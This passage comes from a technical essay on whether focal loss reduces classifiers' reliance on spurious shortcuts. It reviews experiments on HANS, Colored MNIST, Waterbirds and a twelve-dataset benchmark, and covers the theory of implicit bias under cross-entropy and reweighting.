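The shortcut's contribution approaches a limit of 1.47 under cross-entropy and 0.49 under focal loss. But the intended feature's contribution also grows only a third as fast under focal loss, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps divided by 1 + gamma, and decisions depend on the ratio of the two contributions. After 1,000 steps, the shortcut contributes 2.5 times as much as the intended feature under cross-entropy and 1.4 times as much under focal loss. By 100,000 steps, the ratios are 0.24 and 0.20, so the late classifiers differ mostly in confidence.

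The slow decline agrees with a theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues about the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. They proved that the ratio falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. With unlimited time, this classifier would ignore the shortcut, because the widest-margin boundary doesn't use it. When they trained it for a finite time, the shortcut's share of the weights seemed to level off at a value that was higher for stronger correlations.

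They also tested whether the number of examples alone has this effect on neural networks. Their control dataset contained every image twice, once with an added cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing half until it outnumbered the other ten to one, without adding any new images. Networks trained on this unbalanced dataset relied more on the cue, both in a digit task and in CIFAR-10 with a coloured line drawn on each picture. Copying an example ten times is the same as giving it ten times the weight, so this is fairly direct evidence that weights can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. In most real datasets, however, the minority also has fewer distinct images, and reweighting cannot add more.

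### Which feature does a network learn first?

In the two-feature example, the model learned the shortcut first because it was larger. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the order of learning in real networks by swapping the roles of two attributes. In Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in colour, each digit nearly always has its own colour. A network can learn to name the digit, with colour as the potential shortcut, or to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object nearly always comes with its own kind of image damage, such as noise or blur. In each case, the potential shortcut matched the label on 99% of the training images. The accuracies below are for test images in which the two attributes were independent.

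| Label | Potential shortcut | Trained on the 99% data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Type of damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Type of damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it does serious harm only when the network has to learn the harder of the two attributes. A strongly correlated cue therefore becomes a shortcut in practice only if it is also easier to learn than the intended feature.

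Nam and colleagues then plotted the training loss separately for images that followed the shortcut and for counter-examples. When the cue was the easier attribute, the loss on the images that followed it quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on the counter-examples rose at first and fell only after the other loss was close to zero. A rising loss means p_t is falling, so the counter-examples became harder than they were before training, as in the two-feature example, where their p_t falls from 0.5 to 0.06. This is the best evidence that counter-examples have a low p_t once the network has learned the shortcut. When the cue was the harder attribute, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The focal factor would then give both groups similar weights, which is harmless because there is no shortcut to remove.

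These networks used cross-entropy. Focal loss should narrow the gap in p_t, because it limits confidence in the shortcut, but the order should stay the same.

A theoretical result explains why the gap opens so early. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network trained with squared error. In the first iterations, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows at a constant rate. For the intended feature, that rate is proportional to its squared size times the share of examples in the class. For the shortcut, it is proportional to its squared size times the difference between how often it appears with that class and with the other one. In the two-feature example, this gives 0.5 × 0.01 for the intended feature and 0.45 × 1 for the shortcut,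 the same factor of 90 as before. If the shortcut is large enough and the majority outnumbers the minority by enough, the theorem guarantees that the two groups' outputs move far enough apart to tell nearly all of their members apart by the output alone.

SPARE, the method built on this result, looks for that separation by clustering the outputs within each class. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% of each class in one colour, a small convolutional network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data. SPARE found its groups after one pass on CelebA and two on Waterbirds, where the networks had been pretrained on other photographs. For a network trained from scratch on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the clusters were clear by the eighth pass and revealed a shortcut that had not been added deliberately, the use of green leaves to identify insects. How early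 these groups appear is not the only factor in how well they work for setting weights.

### Why the order is not guaranteed

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it points to the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with two features, an intended one that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, and varied how large the shortcut was in the input. When the shortcut was large enough, networks preferred it even when it was less reliable, and this preference grew with the number of layers. Similarly, a ResNet-18 network trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the poorer guide to the label. This may help explain why backgrounds, which fill most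 of a photograph, are such common shortcuts.

Hermann and colleagues found relatively little of this bias in linear models, but a clear bias once they added a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity. The two-feature classifier is linear, so it probably understates the problem. Its preference for the shortcut fades with enough training, but a deep network's may persist.

Predictivity and availability also interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how readily a network learns different labels on Waterbirds and found that a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label increased. Learning speed also depended on the particular shortcut, even within this dataset. Of two shortcut labels constructed for the same images, the network initially learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

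The strongest evidence that networks don't always learn the shortcut before the intended feature comes from Qiu and colleagues. They built datasets from strings of +1s and -1s in which one rule, the intended feature, always gave the label, and a second rule, the shortcut, agreed with it on a chosen share of examples. In some datasets both rules were parities, meaning products of a fixed set of entries. A product of 4 entries is much easier to learn than a product of 10, and when the shortcut used fewer entries than the intended feature, the network learned the shortcut first and the intended feature much later. In other datasets the rules were "staircases", sums in which each term builds on the one before, and the network learned parts of both at the same time.

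Qiu and colleagues tested two methods that use difficulty early in training to identify minority examples, SPARE and Just Train Twice. They compared the examples each method picked with the true minority using the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. Both methods did well on the parity data. On the staircase data and a harder set of composite images, the best score stayed below 0.5, and giving extra weight to the chosen examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. The study didn't include plain focal loss, but focal loss also relies on difficulty. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are, because the shortcuts are much simpler than the intended feature. If they are right, success on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will work when the shortcut is nearly as complicated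 as the real task.

Difficulty can also keep a network from using the intended feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gave networks five simple features that were each right 60% of the time and one complex feature that was always right. Each feature was the parity of a bit string, and longer strings made it harder to learn. With 8,000 training examples, both a plain feed-forward network and a Transformer fitted about 99.9% of the data, but they mostly failed to use the complex feature once it was 10 bits or longer. When the simple features were only 2 bits long, the networks could use complex features of up to 12 bits. Where they failed, they had evidently memorised the thousands of examples that contradicted the simple features. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the feed-forward network but often made the Transformer worse.

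### Gradient, accuracy and reliance

Discussions of focal loss tend to conflate three claims about its effects: that minority examples dominate the gradient, that accuracy on those examples rises, and that the model no longer uses the shortcut.

Giving the counter-examples most of the gradient doesn't guarantee any gain in accuracy. The shortcut-only classifier still got every counter-example wrong after focal loss had given them nearly all of the gradient. A network that can use other features might fit them by learning the intended feature, but that depends on whether it has begun to represent that feature and whether memorising the counter-examples is easier.

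A rise in accuracy on the *training* minority may come entirely from memorisation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) demonstrates this in a linear task with a feature that is always right. The trained model reached a loss of around 10^-9, so it had fitted every counter-example. But it classified the majority with the shortcut, overfitted the rest, and did worse than chance on test data. A model that relied mostly on the reliable feature would have scored at least 50% on both groups.

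Accuracy on *new* minority examples is much better evidence, because memorising doesn't help there, but a classifier can get them right and still use the shortcut. After 10,000 steps, the two-feature classifier gets every example right under both losses, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. Suppose it is then tested on a counter-example in which the intended feature has only a third of its usual strength, such as a waterbird on land half hidden by a branch. Under cross-entropy, the intended feature contributes 1.18 towards the correct class and the shortcut contributes 1.53 towards the wrong one. Under focal loss, the figures are 0.56 and 0.60. Both classifiers get the example wrong, and a test set of fully visible birds would not have revealed this weakness.

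Qiu and colleagues found the same persistence in neural networks. When the correlation was strong, they could still decode the shortcut from the network's last hidden layer long after the network had learned the intended feature, and the shortcut's weights stayed large even with a penalty on large weights. When the correlation was about 0.6, the shortcut gradually faded. They also found that separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and that retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved worst-group accuracy mainly by shrinking the weights on the shortcut's neurons. A network can therefore learn the intended feature well while each of its decisions still depends partly on the shortcut. Showing that focal loss has removed this reliance requires changing the shortcut while keeping the intended feature fixed, and finding that the predictions stay the same.

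## Does plain focal loss reduce shortcut use in experiments?

HANS comes close to such a test. Every sentence pair in it contains the word-overlap cue, but the cue gives the right answer for only half of them, so a network has to use something else in the sentences to score above 50%.

Rajič and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on focal loss and shortcuts, using HANS. They trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and InferSent, an older recurrent network. They trained each on MultiNLI and, separately, on SNLI, an earlier inference dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. They compared cross-entropy with focal loss at gammas of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, without a class weight, and trained five networks at each setting. They took all other training settings from previous work and kept them fixed.

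They kept each network as it was at the point in training when its validation loss was lowest. For MultiNLI, they validated on pairs that do not closely resemble the training pairs, hoping that these would better predict performance on unfamiliar data. They tested on a separate set of pairs that are more like the training pairs, and also reported accuracy on its "hard" subset, the pairs whose label a shallow model cannot guess from the hypothesis alone. The results for BERT trained on MultiNLI, with standard deviations over the five runs for HANS, were as follows.

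| Gamma | MultiNLI test | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 83.8% | 76.1% | 52.2% ± 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 52.8% ± 1.3 |
| 1 | 83.7% | 75.8% | 53.6% ± 2.0 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 54.9% ± 3.1 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% ± 3.2 |
| 10 | 81.8% | 73.5% | 56.2% ± 5.8 |

The rise of 7.3 points at a gamma of 5 is too large to attribute to random seeds. The other three combinations also improved. BERT trained on SNLI rose from 58.1% to 63.3%, and InferSent gained about two points on each dataset. In all four cases, the HANS score was highest at a gamma of 5 and lower at a gamma of 10. The best BERT network trained on MultiNLI still scored less than ten points above a model that only follows the rule.

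The hard subset is arguably a fairer test of focal loss than HANS. It concerns a second shortcut in MultiNLI, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone, for instance from a negation word. Ordinary MultiNLI data includes pairs on which this shortcut fails, so focal loss has examples to upweight, whereas very few training pairs contradict the rules HANS tests. If focal loss made the network depend less on the hypothesis alone, accuracy on the hard subset should rise, or at least fall by less than overall accuracy. At a gamma of 5, it fell by 1.7 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.2. The subset is an imperfect measure because it includes many pairs that the networks classified easily, but the results show no sign of reduced reliance on the shortcut.

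### Does the network judge better, or just say "entailed" less often?

A network may score higher on HANS because it has become better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, or because it has become less likely to answer "entailed" in general. Rajič and colleagues report accuracy for each label within each of the three rules that HANS covers. The second and third columns below show the averages over the rules, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

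| Gamma | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 99.2% | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 11.2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 27.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 19.8% | 92.7% | 0.6 |

With cross-entropy, BERT labeled almost every pair as entailed. As gamma rose, its accuracy increased on non-entailed pairs and fell on entailed ones, slowly at first and then drastically. At a gamma of 10, accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS was 15% for entailed pairs and 90% for non-entailed ones. InferSent shifted even further, getting only about 1% of the entailed pairs right, for a total score of 49.8%. A network that predicts "non-entailed" regardless of the sentences no longer follows the word-overlap rule, but it hasn't learned to use sentence structure.

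The separation column makes the comparison fairer by allowing for a change in willingness. Suppose a network gives each pair a score for entailment and answers "entailed" when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of entailed pairs and of non-entailed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. The two accuracies, a_E on entailed pairs and a_N on non-entailed ones, then determine how far apart the centres of the curves lie, in standard deviations:

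$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(a_E) + \Phi^{-1}(a_N)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but not d′, so an increase in d′ would indicate better discrimination. For BERT trained on MultiNLI, d′ stays at 1.0 up to a gamma of 2 and then falls. By this measure, the cross-entropy network would get about 34% of the non-entailed pairs right if its threshold were moved to match focal loss's 92% on entailed pairs, compared with 27% for focal loss.

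This calculation is rough because it assumes normal distributions, uses averages over five runs, and is sensitive to small errors when an accuracy is close to 100%. But the separation is also lower at a gamma of 5 than with cross-entropy within each of the three parts of HANS. The gain on HANS is therefore about what we would expect from a network that had become less likely to predict "entailed" without learning anything new about the sentences.

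The most encouraging results come from BERT trained on SNLI. On the word-overlap part of HANS, a gamma of 5 raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 44.8% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy on entailed pairs only from 98.7% to 89.6%. This is a large practical improvement, although results varied by around ten points between runs and the separation again fell slightly, from 2.1 to 1.8. The benefit didn't extend to the other two parts of HANS, where these networks still got only 17% and 10% of the non-entailed pairs right.

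The collapse at a gamma of 10 may instead come from how HANS is scored. HANS has two labels, while these networks choose among three, so scoring requires merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailed". The merging method hardly matters when a network is confident, but it can change the result when the probabilities are close. If a network gives entailment 45%, neutral 30% and contradiction 25%, its top answer is entailment, but adding the other two probabilities gives 55% for "non-entailed". Focal loss flattens probabilities, so under that kind of scoring it would produce more "non-entailed" answers even if the network's ranking of the three labels never changed. That would help explain how a network can classify 82% of the MultiNLI test pairs correctly and still label most of the simple entailments in HANS "non-entailed".

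Rajič and colleagues also attribute much of what they saw to lower confidence. At a gamma of 10, BERT's probabilities for the correct labels of the MultiNLI test pairs clustered around 0.5. They describe this effect as regularisation.

### The effect of longer training

The gain on HANS depended on when training stopped. Rajič and colleagues noticed that the networks did better on their test sets in later epochs, but they could not justify choosing those versions from their validation data. When they trained BERT on MultiNLI without early stopping, cross-entropy reached 64.8% on HANS and the best focal loss setting reached 65.2%. That difference is smaller than either standard deviation (about 1.0 and 0.8), and they chose gamma by its score on HANS itself, following earlier papers, so the result is not evidence that focal loss helps.

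Training longer with cross-entropy raised the HANS score by 12.6 points, compared with the 7.3 points that focal loss added under early stopping. Accuracy on the MultiNLI test pairs was 84.1%, so the longer training did not reduce it. The best gamma in this comparison was only 0.5, so a gamma of 5, which had clearly worked best before, gave no advantage once every network trained to the end.

Early stopping could explain both results. Under cross-entropy, overconfidence can make the validation loss rise while accuracy holds steady, and early stopping then ends the run. With focal loss, the validation loss may keep falling for longer, so some of the apparent benefit of a high gamma could come from extra training. This is a serious possibility, given how much the length of training mattered. The published scores aren't enough to test it, because that would require comparing the networks after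 the same number of epochs.

The gain in the controlled comparison was small compared with those already reported for other methods. Rajič and colleagues list earlier results on the same two datasets, where methods that adjust training using an estimate of each example's bias improved HANS accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points over cross-entropy. They recommend such methods over plain focal loss.

### Adding the missing counter-examples

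MultiNLI contains only about 250 counter-examples to the HANS rules among roughly 433,000 pairs, so the first experiment may have failed because premise 2, that the training data contain counter-examples, barely held. The second experiment addresses this possibility. Rajič and colleagues added 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from the HANS training set to MultiNLI and trained BERT again, with early stopping as before. About half of the added pairs would be counter-examples, so the larger addition roughly tripled their number. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs alone, averaged over the three rules.

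| Gamma | No HANS pairs added | 100 added | 1,000 added | 1,000 added, non-entailed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 60.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 60.7% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 57.2% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 61.5% | 67.6% | 47.7% |

With 100 added pairs, the scores varied so much between runs that the small advantage at a gamma of 5 means little. With 1,000 added pairs, focal loss clearly did worse. Each increase in gamma lowered the score, for a total drop of 27 points, while the standard deviations were only 3.6 to 4.7.

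This result bears on the hypothesis that counter-examples are present but cross-entropy gives them too little weight. The added counter-examples made up little more than 0.1% of the training data, yet the model trained with cross-entropy learned from them very well. The main obstacle before had apparently been the lack of counter-examples rather than their weight. This is consistent with how the gradients behave, since an example with p_t near zero already receives close to the largest gradient cross-entropy can give.

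Accuracy also fell most on non-entailed pairs, the examples that focal loss should have emphasised. Between cross-entropy and focal loss with a gamma of 5, it dropped by half on these pairs, but only from 94% to 87% on entailed pairs. If giving hard examples more weight were the remedy for the word-overlap shortcut, this is the setting where it should have shown an advantage.

HANS training and test pairs come from the same sort of sentence templates, so a score of 94% may partly reflect familiarity with the templates. A network could reach that score and still rely on word overlap in ordinary text. The comparison therefore measures how efficiently a network learns with each loss from a few hundred counter-examples of one narrow type.

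Rajič and colleagues raise the other two themselves. They tuned only gamma, to limit computation, and took the learning rate and other settings from work with cross-entropy. They also decided when to stop training using pairs that were a poor guide to performance on HANS, and they suspect that this left their networks underfitted and unable to benefit from focal loss. With more training, a network with a gamma of 5 might have caught up on the added pairs. However, they did not report this experiment without early stopping, and the first experiment suggests that longer training helps cross-entropy at least as much.

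They argue that the consistent trends across two networks and two datasets support their conclusion despite these gaps. That seems right for the decline in ordinary accuracy, which appeared in every combination. The test with added counter-examples used only BERT and MultiNLI, so it would be worth repeating with a tuned learning rate.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) compares focal loss with its own method for image classification. Its main dataset, Multi-Color MNIST, shows handwritten digits on a background whose left and right halves have different colours. In the training images, each digit usually appears with a particular left colour and a particular right colour, so a model can use either colour as a shortcut to predict the digit. In the test images, each colour matches the digit half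 the time.

In every version of the dataset, the colour on the right was the usual one in 95% of the training images. The colour on the left was the usual one in 95% to 99.5% of them, depending on the version. A small network with three hidden layers was trained on each version for 100 epochs, with three random seeds. Focal loss used a gamma of 2 and an alpha of 0.25, the values from the original work on object detection. The table compares focal loss with plain cross-entropy on the test images that matter most, those where the left colour is misleading.

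| Left colour is the usual one | Misleading left, usual right: cross-entropy | Same images: focal loss | Both misleading: cross-entropy | Same images: focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% of training images | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 27.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 98% | 64.4% | 15.9% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

A network that followed only the left colour would score zero in all of these columns, so the focal-loss network's lower scores mean that it relied on the left colour more than the plain one did. The difference was largest when counter-examples were most common, with a misleading left colour in 2% of the training images. The cross-entropy network had learned enough from these images to classify 64% of such test images correctly when the right colour could help, while the focal-loss network classified 16% correctly.

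Focal loss did not compensate for this on the other images. With the same training data, accuracy on images where only the right colour was misleading was 96.6% with cross-entropy and 85.1% with focal loss. When the two shortcuts were equally strong, at 95% each, these accuracies were 91.1% and 63.7%. Averaged over all four combinations of matching and misleading colours, accuracy on the three versions in the table was 51.8%, 57.4% and 68.3% with cross-entropy, and 49.2%, 50.3% and 51.7% with focal loss. (The 49.2% figure is probably slightly off, because the four accuracies behind it average 49.9%.) Both networks classified every image correctly when both colours matched, so neither could score below 25% on this average.

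Li and colleagues conclude that methods which concentrate on hard examples are unsuitable for removing biases, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because they tried only one setting of focal loss. That setting was chosen for a detector that separates objects from background, and they did not tune it for classifying ten digits. Alpha was designed to balance two classes, so a value of 0.25 has no natural meaning with ten. Focal loss was also a side comparison in an appendix, and researchers have less reason to optimize a baseline than the method they are proposing.

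A careful choice of gamma might have closed much of the 48-point gap, but it is less likely to have produced a gain, since a gamma of 0 would only have restored the plain network's result.

The second shortcut also complicates the result. An image with a misleading left colour is a counter-example to the first shortcut but usually not to the second, because most such images still have the usual right colour. A network can therefore fit most of the hard images by switching from one colour to the other. The plain network seems to have done this to some extent, since it scored 64.4% when the right colour could help and 12.4% when it couldn't. Focal loss did worse on both groups, so switching between shortcuts doesn't explain its poor results. Li and colleagues also tested other methods on the usual version of the dataset, which has a single colour shortcut, but they left out focal loss, so their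 results don't show how it would do against one shortcut alone.

### A tuned comparison on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard*, the benchmark study by Yang and colleagues, addresses the complaint about tuning by giving focal loss and ERM the same treatment as the other methods it compared, on twelve datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, with focal loss's gamma drawn from between 0.5 and 5. They chose the best combination on validation data, then retrained with it using three random seeds.

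The figures below are worst-group accuracies on test data. Neither the training set nor the validation set had group labels in this comparison, so Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-*class* accuracy on the validation set. People recommend focal loss for this situation, in which nobody has marked the shortcut. The first four datasets are those that Yang and colleagues classify as containing a spurious correlation.

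| Dataset | Task | ERM | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird, on land or water | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 71.6% ± 0.8 |
| CelebA | blond hair | 57.6% ± 0.8 | 56.9% ± 3.4 |
| MetaShift | cats, mostly indoors, or dogs, mostly outdoors | 82.1% ± 0.8 | 81.0% ± 0.4 |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia in X-rays from two sources | 50.1% ± 0.9 | 50.0% ± 0.9 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | 63.2% ± 1.2 | 61.9% ± 1.1 |
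| MultiNLI | entailment between sentences | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 62.4% ± 2.0 |
| ImageNetBG | objects on unfamiliar backgrounds | 76.8% ± 0.9 | 71.9% ± 1.2 |
| NICO++ | objects in varied surroundings | 35.0% ± 4.1 | 30.6% ± 2.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | any illness in a chest X-ray | 68.6% ± 0.2 | 68.7% ± 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | death, predicted from clinical notes | 80.4% ± 0.2 | 70.9% ± 9.8 |
| CheXpert | any illness in a chest X-ray | 41.7% ± 3.4 | 42.1% ± 4.0 |
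| Living17 | animals of unfamiliar kinds | 27.7% ± 1.1 | 26.9% ± 0.6 |
| Average | | 59.9% | 57.9% |

Focal loss beat ERM on only three of the twelve datasets, and on two of those by less than half a point. Its average was two points lower. The gap shrinks to 1.3 points without MIMICNotes, where the three focal-loss runs varied greatly.

The average also includes problems other than shortcut learning, such as test groups that don't appear in training. The four datasets with a spurious correlation give a more informative comparison for shortcuts. On these, ERM averaged 64.7% and focal loss 64.9%, a negligible difference. The benchmark therefore doesn't show the large harm seen on the coloured digits, but it doesn't support focal loss as a remedy either.

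The CXRMultisite dataset recreates the problem of the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. Yang and colleagues selected its images so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one hospital's collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another's. Worst-group accuracy was 50% with both focal loss and ERM. Weighting the two classes by their size raised it to 61.4%. Class weights don't account for the shortcut, but they helped here because pneumonia was also very rare in the dataset.

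CheXpert shows the same contrast more strongly, with 73.7% for class weighting and about 42% for both ERM and focal loss. Focal loss's result is a little surprising, since the method was invented to deal with a rare class. But Lin's detector combined the focal factor with a class weight, and these results suggest that the focal factor alone is a poor substitute for that weight.

### How strong is the Waterbirds result?

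The best evidence for plain focal loss in the three studies comes from Waterbirds, the only shortcut dataset on which it had a clear lead. It also raised average test accuracy there from 84.1% to 89.3% and reduced calibration error from 12.9% to 6.9%. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the test set, so the higher average accuracy could well mean that the network used the background less.

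Focal loss's 2.5-point lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy may not be reliable. ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.7 points, almost twice that lead. ERM also had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods compared on this dataset, including several not designed to deal with shortcuts, so focal loss may have beaten an unusually poor set of ERM runs.

A separate comparison of network types in the same paper makes this more likely. The same kind of pretrained ResNet, again trained with ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 67.0% on Waterbirds when Yang and colleagues selected the model without group labels, and 76.5% when they used group labels to select it. Choosing among ordinary training runs therefore changed worst-group accuracy by more than focal loss did, and the better of the two selected models beat focal loss.

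Using group labels to choose gamma did not improve focal loss's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an idealised rule that selects the model that does best on that measure on the test set itself. Focal loss stayed at 71.6%, while weighting each group by its size reached 86.9%. No value of gamma among the 16 combinations they tried came close to that.

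### Changing the background

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on groups, and so measure only indirectly how much a network uses the shortcut. ImageNetBG is closer to an intervention. Networks train on photographs of nine kinds of object with their natural backgrounds, then are tested on images of the same kinds of object with the backgrounds replaced by random ones. A network that depends on the background does badly because the test backgrounds are unrelated to the label.

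On this dataset, accuracy on the worst class was 76.8% with ERM and 71.9% with focal loss. The difference is several times the standard deviation, so focal loss did make the networks worse at handling changed backgrounds. They may not have used the background more, because a network that had learned the objects less well would also lose accuracy after the change. Distinguishing these explanations would require each network's accuracy on the original photographs. Either way, focal loss did not raise accuracy on this test, as a method that removed reliance on backgrounds should have.

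### Newer models and methods

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and their networks are small by present standards. Rajič and colleagues thought more capable language models, which learn more from each example, might benefit more from focal loss. Such a model might learn the intended rule from a few hard examples, whereas BERT mainly adjusted its confidence. These experiments did not test this, since their largest language model was BERT.

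The closest experiment to a direct test for AI safety is the toxic-comment task in CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points lower with focal loss, about one standard deviation. Modern safety classifiers and reward models differ from the BERT classifier used in that test in size and training, so the result is little more than a reason to doubt that focal loss would help them.

Some later work on the same datasets does not change the loss used to train the main network. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best averages, 66.2% and 66.1%, came from two methods that train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) builds on that finding and evaluates a new method on nine of the twelve datasets. The method trains a network with ERM, freezes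 everything except the last layer, and replaces that layer with a group of classifiers. A penalty on similarity pushes the classifiers to rely on different features, in the hope that when one relies on the background, another will rely on the bird.

To and colleagues report that their method often beats earlier ones in worst-group accuracy. The method is based on nearly the opposite premise from focal loss, whose use here rests on the assumption that a network needs more weight on hard examples before it learns the intended feature. If ordinary training already produces usable features on datasets like Waterbirds, as the success of last-layer retraining suggests, the remaining problem is how the network combines them, and reweighting the whole training run may be an inefficient way to fix it.

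## Why can the reweighting fade when a network fits every training example?

Reweighting a whole training run may also be inefficient because the weights lose influence as training continues. Byrd and Lipton tested for this effect by training networks with very unequal weights for far longer than usual. They took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images of each, and reduced the weight of one class to create 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained nine networks with each weighting for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

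Early in training, networks labelled more test images as dogs when dogs had the greater weight, as expected. This effect then shrank, and by the end the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights. Every network's final test accuracy was between 80% and 85%. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. The first figure is slightly raised because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which averages out some of the randomness. Even so, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random starting points.

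BERT showed the same pattern when trained to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, however, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, and researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. In all of these experiments, the weights began to lose their effect long after the network had reached perfect accuracy on its training data.

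The effect of the weights depends on whether the network can fit the training set by any means, including memorising wrong labels. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels in each class of cat and dog images. With the original labels, a good enough classifier could get every image right, so the weights might have made little difference only because the two classes never conflicted. After the flips, no rule based on the animals could fit the data, but the network could still memorise the wrong labels, and the weights again made little difference.

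These weights were fixed for each class, whereas the focal factor differs between examples and changes during training. Applying the result to focal loss therefore requires explaining why the weights fade.

### Why fixed weights drop out

A model that can't fit all of its data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, has to make errors somewhere, and the example weights influence where. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have this trade-off, but many decision boundaries would fit the data equally well, and training arrives at one of them.

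Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which one for linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier with coefficients w can classify every training example correctly. Multiplying all the coefficients by a number above 1 then lowers the cross-entropy further, so the coefficients never stop growing. The decisions depend only on the direction of w, and the theorem shows where that direction ends up:

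$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that every training margin is at least } 1$$

Here t is the number of training steps. The vector ŵ gives the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so it matters less as log t grows.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. At a large margin m, the gradient of cross-entropy is about e^(-m), so the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of the gradient. These examples, the *support vectors*, determine the boundary. If an example has a fixed weight a, its gradient becomes

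$$a\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log a)}$$

A weight of a therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by log a. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5, which matters a lot when margins are around 1 but is negligible once they are large enough.

However, margins grow slowly. The support vectors have margins of roughly log t, which is only about 14 after a million steps, so a shift of 5.5 could still affect the boundary. The distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

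Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that fixed weights leave this final direction unchanged as long as they all lie between 1/M and M for some constant M. The weights affect only how quickly training approaches it. Their bound on the remaining distance has the form

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,a) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

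In this formula, n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest achievable margin (unrelated to focal loss's gamma), and p* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin boundary. The middle term measures the mismatch between p* and the weights a, so giving more weight to the examples nearest the boundary should speed up training. This gives some theoretical support for emphasising hard examples. But the reweighting only makes the classifier reach the maximum-margin boundary sooner, which doesn't help if that boundary relies on the shortcut.

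When a linear classifier can't separate the data, the weights do affect the final result, as the straight-line example suggests.

### The same limit for focal loss

Unlike a fixed weight, the focal factor tends to zero as p_t approaches 1, so it doesn't stay within the range from 1/M to M. One can still apply Soudry's theorem to focal loss by treating the factor and the cross-entropy as a single loss.

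Let z be an example's margin, so that p_t = 1/(1 + e^(-z)). When z is large, both 1 - p_t and -log(p_t) are close to e^(-z), which gives

$$(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,(-\log p_t) \;\approx\; e^{-\gamma z}\,e^{-z} = e^{-(\gamma+1)z}$$

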